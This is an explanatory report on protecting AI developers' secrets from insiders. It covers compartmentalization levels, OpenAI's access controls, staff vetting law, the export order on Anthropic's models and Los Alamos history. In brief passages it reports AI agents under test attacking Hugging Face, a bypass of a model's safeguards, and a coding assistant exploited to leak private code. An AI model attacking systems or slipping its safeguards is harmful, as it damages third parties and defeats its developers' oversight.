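| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings and no staff in common | An administrative office forwards her question, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on a removable drive | The same, and the attacker must mount a separate operation against every other compartment |

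ISL2 adds little burden, since it mostly requires managers to stop sharing things by default. ISL3 is about as strict as the controls at many defense contractors, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to restrict daily work noticeably. At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and anyone who moves between the two has to wait out a cooling-off period.

Dr. Chen is an easy case because she has one clear question that somebody else can answer in a page. But when the hypothetical team had to debug a test run that went wrong, nobody knew whether to ask about the code, the data or the chips, so nobody could have written the right summary. If the team needed 20 questions to find the fault and each answer took a working day, an afternoon's work would take four weeks.

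Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the ban on sharing staff between top compartments is especially hard to apply in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They advise companies to organize work so that few people need access to more than one compartment. Scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime nuclear weapons laboratory, also had to combine specialties.

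A company could compartmentalize by project instead of by specialty, grouping the people who handle code, data and evaluation for one training method. They could then debug freely, but each would know the whole method, so a spy would need to recruit only one of them. Compartments by specialty limit what one person can betray, but they would have hindered the hypothetical team, which found its fault at the boundary between specialties.

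Developers also have to share information between project compartments at some point. A developer trains its flagship model with its best data, architecture and training methods, and somebody has to make them work together. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want no single insider to be able to obtain a complete set of insights, but the people who assemble the flagship model would come close to having one.

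### OpenAI's attempts to narrow access

OpenAI has spent several years moving away from broad access. Much of the reporting on this relies on unnamed sources, so some of it is hard to check.

Reuters reported in November 2026 (in a story republished by NDTV) that some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five unnamed people familiar with the matter said employees took their concerns to top executives and the board, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

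In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. That April, OpenAI told staff and the board about a break-in but did not inform the FBI, because executives saw no threat to national security, according to two people cited in Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). OpenAI has said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If the hacker found details of GPT-4 there, any employee could have read them too.

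Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three unnamed people told Reuters about the memo and said he shared it with some board members after the hack. Aschenbrenner left in 2024 and says OpenAI fired him for raising security concerns. The company denies this was the reason.

By early 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an investigator to detect insider threats, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The job included helping to introduce data loss prevention, so the company may have had little of it before.

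In July 2025 the Financial Times reported much broader restrictions at OpenAI. It cited several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a policy called "information tenting", OpenAI limited who could see sensitive algorithms and new products. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the policy also limited who could discuss projects in shared spaces. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners and that its computers could not connect to outside systems without approval.

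Press accounts linked the restrictions to DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of copying its model. But Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, describes an earlier example of "tenting", or restricting information to designated team members, during the development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's model came out, so it was already restricting information on at least one project. DeepSeek probably sped up the change.

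Tenting resembles ISL2 or ISL3, depending on how far software enforced it. It apparently left a lot of material widely accessible within the company. The five people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI had kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. They also said much of its research documentation had been on GitHub and Slack.

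Some evidence suggests that the monorepo was a weak point. Hacktron AI, a security company, said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk. A year after the reports of tenting, an attacker who compromised a few accounts could evidently still reach a great deal of code.

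The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw messages from this exchange, but the claim that OpenAI then added no safeguards comes only from the employees.

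A single unnamed source told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. A second source also said that he had taken charge of securing internal systems.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. A spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. In early November it announced another "internal security sprint" and rewards of up to $172,000 for people who report exceptional flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*.

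OpenAI's reply and its critics' account can both be true. The reply covers only "much of" the most sensitive work, and a company can restrict access to its most secret projects while leaving thousands of useful details in a shared repository. Some of the five people were also describing past practices. Outsiders can't tell how many valuable insights remain in the monorepo today.

### Weights behind an interface

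Few employees need a copy of the model weights, so OpenAI could say that its weights were not in the monorepo. The evaluator in the example needs to question the test model and read its answers, but she doesn't need the weights file. A developer can keep the weights on a few servers and let staff use them through a controlled interface that accepts approved requests and returns only the results. Moving the file then becomes rare, so the company can require two-person control for each move.

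Such an interface still leaks a little information about the weights with each answer. Researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models through the company's ordinary public interface. Experts differ widely on how much an attacker could recover this way, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A developer can at least limit and log the requests.

An interface can also hide some ideas. One ISL3 measure is a system that assembles the secret parts of a job only when the job runs, then removes or restricts the assembled copy. With this system, the infrastructure engineer could have started the test run without reading the sorting rule, but she would have needed to read it when the error jumped on the second day. People can use weights without understanding them, but they have to know a method to repair or improve it.

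A developer can therefore protect its weights more strictly than its ideas, which slows research much less than protecting both strictly would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth security level for its weights but only the second for its insights.

### AI assistants that can read everything

The hypothetical researcher might ask an internal AI assistant to check the records for whether anyone has tried training on the hardest text last. To be useful, the assistant needs to read much of the company's code, documents and messages. If it can read material she can't, it may reveal another compartment's secret to her.

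Letting the assistant search only what its user may open works if the access lists are accurate, but an assistant would quickly find whatever a forgotten permission exposed. In the past, employees may have had access to thousands of documents they would never have had time to read. OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, as NDTV reports.

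A permission check also can't stop an assistant trained on all of the company's code from repeating a secret in that code. From ISL2 onward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the company review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. At ISL4 they would also ban assistants that send developers' work to an outside vendor's servers.

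Outsiders can also exploit an assistant. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, allowed attackers to extract code and passwords from private repositories. The attackers did not need their own access to the repositories because the assistant had the victim's permissions.

A developer could give each compartment its own assistant, with separate training and documents, but the assistants would be less useful. An assistant confined to one compartment couldn't warn a researcher that another team's similar experiment had failed last year, so she might repeat it.

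Assistants do give security staff one advantage, because they can log every question. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case cite questions he allegedly asked an internal AI tool about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

### Speed, and the mistakes that colleagues catch

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because of intense competition. Restrictions do slow work. When OpenAI held up training in August to meet new safety requirements, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that until then "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That pause was about the behavior of AI agents, not spying, but dividing research into compartments can also leave researchers waiting.

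The experts in the RAND study disagreed sharply about security measures that slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified it.

A rough calculation shows how much compartments must reduce the chance of a leak to be worthwhile. If they slow a company's research by 10%, it loses 0.8 months of progress over eight months. If a leak in that period would erase an eight-month lead, the compartments are worthwhile when they reduce the chance of the leak by more than 0.8 ÷ 8, or 10 percentage points. If they slow research by 30%, the reduction has to be more than 30 points.

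Nobody has published a good estimate of either number. The calculation also includes only the company's position in the race. If the secret would help a hostile government build weapons, a much smaller reduction in risk could justify the delay. But the company would bear the whole burden of the delay and receive only part of the benefit, which is a reason to expect companies to choose less security than their governments would like.

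Compartments can also make research worse, which the calculation leaves out. The hypothetical evaluator found the exam questions only because she could search the training data. With less access, she would have approved a trick that worked less well than it seemed, and the company might have spent millions of dollars on it. Colleagues who can see each other's work also notice security problems. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring must have known something about how the company tested its models, and strict compartments would have left fewer people able to notice the problem.

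Most of these benefits come from openness within a team, so a developer can keep them by giving each team free access to its own project and restricting what other teams see. This is roughly the arrangement under ISL2 and ISL3 if compartments correspond to projects. Teams would still miss warnings from other teams, such as news of a failed experiment. The developer could appoint a few experienced researchers to read across several compartments and look for errors and repeated work, but their broad access would make them the first people a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit.

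## Background checks and clearances in an international workforce

A defense contractor would let someone read material from several compartments only if they held a high-level security clearance. An AI developer generally can't get clearances for its research staff, many of whom would not qualify.

### What a clearance requires

An employer has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, and it can do so only if the government has cleared the company itself and the person needs classified information for government work. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines, and automated checks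 continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

Executive Order 12968 (1995) normally limits security clearances to US citizens. A contractor can request limited access for a foreigner with a rare skill, but never access to Top Secret material. Naturalized citizens qualify for clearances, though having close relatives abroad can delay an application or lead to a denial.

An AI developer can sponsor clearances for staff who work on its classified government contracts, but not for everyone who trains its commercial models. Clearances protect classified information, and a private company's new training method isn't classified. Even if Congress opened the system to everyone who trains commercial models, the citizenship rule would still exclude a large part of the workforce.

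Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their staff could not get a security clearance. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That category includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who could not get a clearance must be lower.

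Just Security, citing the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, also reports that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. However, MacroPolo's 2022 edition gave the same 38% for a narrower group, top researchers who already worked at American institutions. A first degree from a Chinese university is also only a rough guide to a researcher's current nationality.

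Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that, according to US immigration data, 219 people were approved for H-1B visas (temporary visas for skilled workers) at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The count leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left since.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

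On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the Commerce Department granted a license. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters, so it disabled both models for everyone.

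The government said it was worried about misuse of the models, not disloyal staff. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access because of the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer opened Mythos 5 in San Francisco, the department would treat that as an export to Canada.

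The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three earlier opinions, the department had also said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for his evidence and criteria, and whether other developers would get similar letters (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

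On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against Amazon's technique and agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic's foreign employees had been shut out of Mythos 5 for 14 days and Fable 5 for 18. Thomas and colleagues write that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

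Defense contractors usually know that a technology is controlled before they assign anyone to it. At Anthropic, an order cut off foreign staff from models that were already on sale and that some of them had presumably helped to build. Other developers could face the same order. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

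A developer can prepare by recording each employee's legal status and which models they can access. It could then remove particular people's access without shutting down a whole team. But these records are sensitive, and managers could misuse them to pass over foreign employees when assigning good projects.

### The government's offer to help with vetting

A week before the letter, President Trump had signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offered help to willing AI companies. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon and the other agencies involved 120 days to develop partnerships that "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint testing and "assisting with personnel vetting". Because this wording makes help with vetting optional, the agencies could meet the October 3 deadline without providing any.

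By early December, neither the agencies nor the leading developers appear to have announced any such help. On December 3, administration officials met with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The White House's account, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gives dates for hiring auditors, convening board committees and adopting internal controls, but doesn't mention personnel vetting. Agencies may be helping quietly, since they rarely publicize counterintelligence work.

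Government help would be valuable because the state has records that a company can't get, such as intelligence reports on foreign recruiters. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation on access. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee could lose their job over a file that neither they nor their manager is allowed to read. People denied a government clearance can normally get written reasons and appeal, so a fair version of the scheme would need similar rights.

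### What the law lets a private employer check

Without the government's help, a developer has to vet people under ordinary employment law. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. Section 1786.16 of the state's Civil Code requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in a separate document, get written consent, and offer the person a copy of the report. An employer that breaks these rules can owe the person $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

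Letting applicants read their background reports is a sensible protection against false rumors for most jobs. It works badly if the applicant is a spy, who could use the report to learn what the investigators missed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show candidates counterintelligence assessments they should not see. Just Security proposes that Congress override the disclosure rules for a few sensitive AI jobs.

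The law already gives developers some flexibility. The notice and consent rules don't apply if the employer suspects the person of misconduct. The rules on outside reports don't cover a company's own investigators, which may be one reason to build an in-house team, though an employer that collects public records itself must still usually give the person a copy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

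Under US law (8 U.S.C. § 1324b), a company with more than three employees may not reject or fire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. The term covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, although green-card holders can lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible. The law makes an exception where a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A defense contractor can therefore insist on citizens for classified work, but an AI developer that voluntarily adopted the same rule would probably break the law.

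| Legal status | Can get a regular security clearance | Deemed-export rule applies | Protected from citizenship discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including naturalized | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green-card holder | No | No | Usually |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | No | Yes |
| Worker on an H-1B visa | No | Yes, if the technology is controlled for their country | No |

Employers may generally reject all applicants who need a visa. But if a company rejected only applicants from China, those applicants could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by national origin. Title VII has an exception for jobs covered by a federal security program, but most research at AI developers falls outside these programs.

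Even aerospace companies have had trouble with these distinctions. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to consider hiring refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders, but the department said the law contained no such limit. The department dropped the case in 2025, after a change of administration, so no court decided the matter.

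Intelligence agencies also use polygraphs, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests. The federal government may test contractors' staff in certain defense and intelligence work, and private security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs have separate exemptions. The exemption most useful to an AI developer covers investigations of a specific loss, including industrial espionage. After giving written notice, the developer could ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the stolen material and the developer reasonably suspects them. It could not fire that person for refusing or failing the test without other evidence. It could not use the exemption to screen new hires.

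### A technology control plan for three jobs

Since a developer can't require everyone to get a clearance, Just Security proposes vetting people according to the harm their access would allow. The developer would write this into a technology control plan, like those defense contractors use for export-controlled technology. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

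Suppose a developer applies the plan to an engineer who builds its customer app, a researcher who tests whether unreleased models can help make weapons, and an administrator who can move the weights.

| | Product engineer | Weapons evaluator | Weights administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Released models and the app's code | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Servers that hold the raw weights |
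| Checks before starting | Identity, immigration status, government lists of restricted people | The same, plus travel, foreign contacts and business ties | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire and a review of finances |
| Checks afterward | New searches of the lists | Logs of all prompts and answers, and repeat reviews | Continuous vetting, and two-person control for every transfer |
| Export license | Rarely needed | May be needed for a foreign national | Needed if the weights are controlled for that person's country |

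The product engineer's checks take little time and would hardly put off a good applicant. If she later asks to try an unreleased model, she needs the same checks as the evaluator, so the company has to link its vetting records to its access system. Otherwise she could change teams and get access with only her earlier, lighter checks.

Export rules are harder to apply to a foreign evaluator, because nobody can know in advance whether a model's answer will contain controlled information. He might ask a model how to make a nerve agent more stable, hoping that it refuses. If it answers correctly, the answer may be controlled military information, in which case the company has exported it to his country by letting him read it. The developer should therefore log what the model writes as well as which files he opens, as Just Security recommends.

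An existing exception may cover some of this technology for a researcher from a partner country. No comparable exception exists for a Chinese national, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for military technical data. The developer would probably have to keep a Chinese researcher out of weapons-related tests and lose his expertise where it needs specialists, although he could still work on most other research. If the company applies for a license for a less sensitive project, he can't do the controlled part of that work while the application is pending.

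Of these jobs, the administrator's is most like one that requires a security clearance. Few people need to move model weights, so the developer can examine each of them thoroughly. Just Security suggests adapting the government's clearance guidelines, including those on foreign influence and financial vulnerability. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. The administrator may still refuse to answer an intrusive questionnaire, in which case the developer should be able to offer a job without access to the weights.

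The proposal leaves a gap in protecting algorithmic insights. A researcher who invents training methods may never move weights or run a weapons test, so he might go through only the evaluator's checks, or even the engineer's, while knowing the company's most valuable secrets. The developer could put him in the top group because of what he knows, but it should then do the same for his teammates and anyone else who can open the team's code. At a company with a broadly shared repository, thousands of people might need the deepest checks, so vetting by access saves money only after the company has narrowed access.

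### Nationality or conduct

Some critics think graded checks are too weak. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies already worked at both companies, but the article gives no evidence for the number. Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First argues that a spy can do damage without stealing a model, simply by finding out what a company is working on and with whom, Mint reports.

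Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have proposed restricting Chinese nationals' access to the US national laboratories. They cite more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025 and China's National Intelligence Law, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), by the news agency IANS. The law requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work.

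Because of the law, the senators have a serious argument against judging people only by their conduct. A researcher may do nothing wrong for ten years, until an official visits her parents in Nanjing and asks for a favor. No check before that visit would find a problem. However, the same pressure can work on a naturalized American with parents in Nanjing, whom a ban on Chinese nationals would not cover. Money can also tempt people with no foreign ties.

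A ban would also exclude many people who would never spy. Just Security warns that it would send talent to competitors abroad, including China, which recruits actively. Evidence from universities supports some of this concern. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that critics accused of singling out scientists of Chinese descent. Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey did not measure how many actually left, and the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond. But a developer with competitors nearby could lose researchers over far milder treatment.

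Just Security recommends judging each person by their contacts and conduct wherever the law permits. Arms export rules already contain a version of this test, which looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, and business or financial ties.

Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging an OpenAI conference room, is a Saudi citizen, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected him. He also has a green card, according to Mint, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him either. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, along with every other green-card holder.

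CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege the engineer exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. A questionnaire when he joined OpenAI or at a later review might have revealed such a contact, but only if he answered honestly, because an employer can't read private WhatsApp messages. Even an honest answer would not have proved much, since engineers from many countries know officials at home who would like them to return.

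OpenAI could see his alleged internal searches about Saudi Arabia without his cooperation. Checks on conduct therefore depend heavily on monitoring at work, and a developer that adopts them to avoid discrimination will have to watch all of its staff more closely. It also has to apply the same threshold to everyone, because investigators who open a file on a Saudi engineer for a search they would ignore from a Canadian are still judging staff by nationality.

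### What vetting can detect

Vetting is good at catching people who lie about facts that someone else has recorded. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it. Employers can expose many of these applicants by checking documents, calling former employers on phone numbers found independently, and meeting new hires in person. None of these checks depends on where an honest applicant was born.

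Vetting is a poor predictor of what people who seem honest will do later. Aldrich Ames, an American citizen, had worked at the CIA for more than two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying. Although he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work, the agency took years to catch him. Ana Montes, also an American citizen, had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting and worked there until her arrest in 2001.

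Ames's spending was a clue because his salary could not explain it, but similar spending would be a weaker clue at an AI developer. According to CBS News, Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined OpenAI. He had no obvious need for money, and buying an expensive house would not have looked suspicious. Investigators could still trace the source of a particular payment, but they would have to look into many employees whose wealth was legitimate.

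Continuous vetting is meant to detect changes in people after they are hired. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, says in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that the traditional approach of verifying someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ames's career supports it.

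Spies are also rare, so even a fairly accurate test mostly flags innocent people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought polygraphs were likely to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent employees would fail too. If they set it to fail only 39 innocent employees, eight of the spies would pass.

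The same arithmetic applies to foreign contacts, unusual travel and any other warning sign that many honest people share, and in an international workforce a great many do. A developer can follow up such signs among 30 people who can move model weights, but among 5,000 employees it would spend most of its time investigating innocent behavior, such as calls to parents abroad.

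## Research organizations that do work under strict controls

Nuclear weapons laboratories, quantitative trading firms and chip makers depend on know-how in their employees' heads. They restrict their staff more than AI developers usually do and still produce new work, so research and strict controls can coexist. But each has help that an AI developer in California lacks.

### The compromise at Los Alamos

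The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept information in compartments. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, let workers know only what their jobs required and forbade them to discuss those jobs with anyone but designated supervisors, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. This suited factories such as the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where operators could watch dials and turn knobs without knowing what their machines produced. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many parts of the project.

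The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, was harder to divide into compartments. Groves planned to run it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not much mind, but many of the people he wanted to hire objected, and Groves backed down. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer wanted free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted that this meant tight controls on what information left it.

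Everyone at Los Alamos needed a clearance. Under the rules Oppenheimer had set by June 1943, cleared staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular facts, and a division leader could give a colleague general access with a written recommendation. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, beyond urging people to think before they spoke, so a scientist who suspected that another group's failed experiment mattered could ask about it.

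Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it included too much talk about the whole project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed both.

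The army controlled contact between Los Alamos and the outside world. It put up two fences, lit the inner one with floodlights, censored personal mail from December 1943 and listened to some long-distance calls. Until fall 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Counterintelligence officers eavesdropped in the Santa Fe hotels and bars that people from the laboratory used, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But scientists were careless with documents inside the fence, and night patrols picked up about 30 unsecured ones a week.

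### What open discussion did for the work

In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from the project's reactors would go off too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. That summer Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Specialists in explosives, metals, fluid dynamics and nuclear physics had to solve one another's problems, and they tested a working bomb within a year. Open discussion very likely helped, but there was no second laboratory with strict compartments for comparison.

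The physicist Richard Feynman described something closer to a comparison in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. A group of young technicians ran punched-card machines that calculated how an implosion would behave, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they improved the procedure themselves and finished nine problems in three months. He had also just taken over the group from a distracted manager, so the ninefold increase in speed can't be credited to the explanation alone.

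Feynman also told how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found staff storing uranium solution in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know the danger, because Groves's rules limiting what sites could share had kept the relevant physics from them. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it kept the results of dangerous-capability tests from the engineers who run its models.

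### What Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave away

Two scientists at wartime Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came with the British mission and worked on the theory of implosion. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the laboratory's youngest scientist. Fuchs passed on detailed information about the bomb's design, and the Department of Energy writes that Hall's material on implosion supplemented and confirmed it. Confirmation is valuable to an intelligence service because a single source may be mistaken or lying.

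The fence at Los Alamos did little to stop Hall and Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviets. Hall handed over his first material in New York in October 1944, while on leave. Fuchs met his courier, Harry Gold, in Santa Fe in June 1945 and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb. The laboratory's isolation did delay Fuchs, because Gold lost touch with him for about half a year after he moved there. Vetting didn't stop Fuchs either, because American officials had accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe. Codebreakers later identified both men from Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but prosecutors never charged Hall.

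Stricter compartments would not have kept Fuchs away from implosion, because implosion was his job, but they could have limited what he learned about everything else. Comparing him with David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos who also spied, gives a rough idea of how much difference that might make. The rules excluded Greenglass from the colloquium because he was not a scientist. He passed on sketches of molds for the explosives, and scientists later described the sketches as crude. The comparison is only rough because Greenglass also knew far less physics than Fuchs and would have understood less of what he heard.

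Oppenheimer's openness therefore sped up the work but let each spy learn more. This was a reasonable choice in wartime. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, four years after the original, because it first had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI developer that made the same choice would have much less time before a rival used a stolen idea, because the rival would already have computers and engineers.

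### How weapons laboratories publish

When the war ended, many scientists who knew how to build an atomic bomb left Los Alamos for universities. Groves had already commissioned the Smyth Report, an official history that the government published in August 1945. Scientists could discuss anything in the report but had to keep the rest secret. AI researchers who change jobs have no similar guide to what they can discuss.

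Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law and its successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone who discloses it to harm the United States can go to prison for life. By 1950, Physics Today was complaining that large parts of physics, chemistry, mathematics and even biology were advancing "in a secrecy imposed by law".

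The weapons laboratories still depend on vetting and need-to-know. Ellen McGehee, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says clearance policies did not change dramatically after the war. But scientists at the laboratories can write for classified journals and speak at classified conferences, where colleagues with clearances judge the work. They can also publish openly after prepublication review. A physicist who models nuclear explosions might earn a reputation outside the laboratory by publishing papers on exploding stars, which involve some of the same physics.

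A Los Alamos speaker quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation says that freedom to explore other subjects helps the laboratory with its main mission. He was not a neutral judge, but this freedom clearly helps recruitment, because a young physicist can accept a secret job while remaining visible in their field.

Like a weapons laboratory, an AI developer could give people who work on secret training methods time for a publishable project on something else. It could also start an internal journal, which would at least help teams avoid repeating one another's failures. But a classified journal advances a weapons scientist's career because the people who read it also decide on promotions and hire for the few other laboratories that do similar work. A hiring manager at Anthropic can't read OpenAI's internal journal. Several developers could share a journal, but each would then give its best methods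 to its competitors.

### Paying traders to wait

Quantitative trading firms use mathematics and software to find patterns in prices before their competitors do. They are private companies with small teams and high pay, and their ideas lose value when a rival learns them. AI developers recruit from these firms because the work requires similar skills. About 150 quantitative researchers attended an Anthropic recruiting event in Manhattan in June 2025, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

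Most of these firms rely on long non-competes. One recruiter quoted in eFinancialCareers' *Citadel's new 21 month non-competes are not even the longest* said 18 to 24 months was now standard for quants. Citadel, one of the largest hedge funds, extended its non-competes to 21 months for some portfolio managers, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Extends Non-Compete to 21 Months to Retain Talent* (2025). Its average had been 12 months in 2020, and rivals' policies were still closer to that length.

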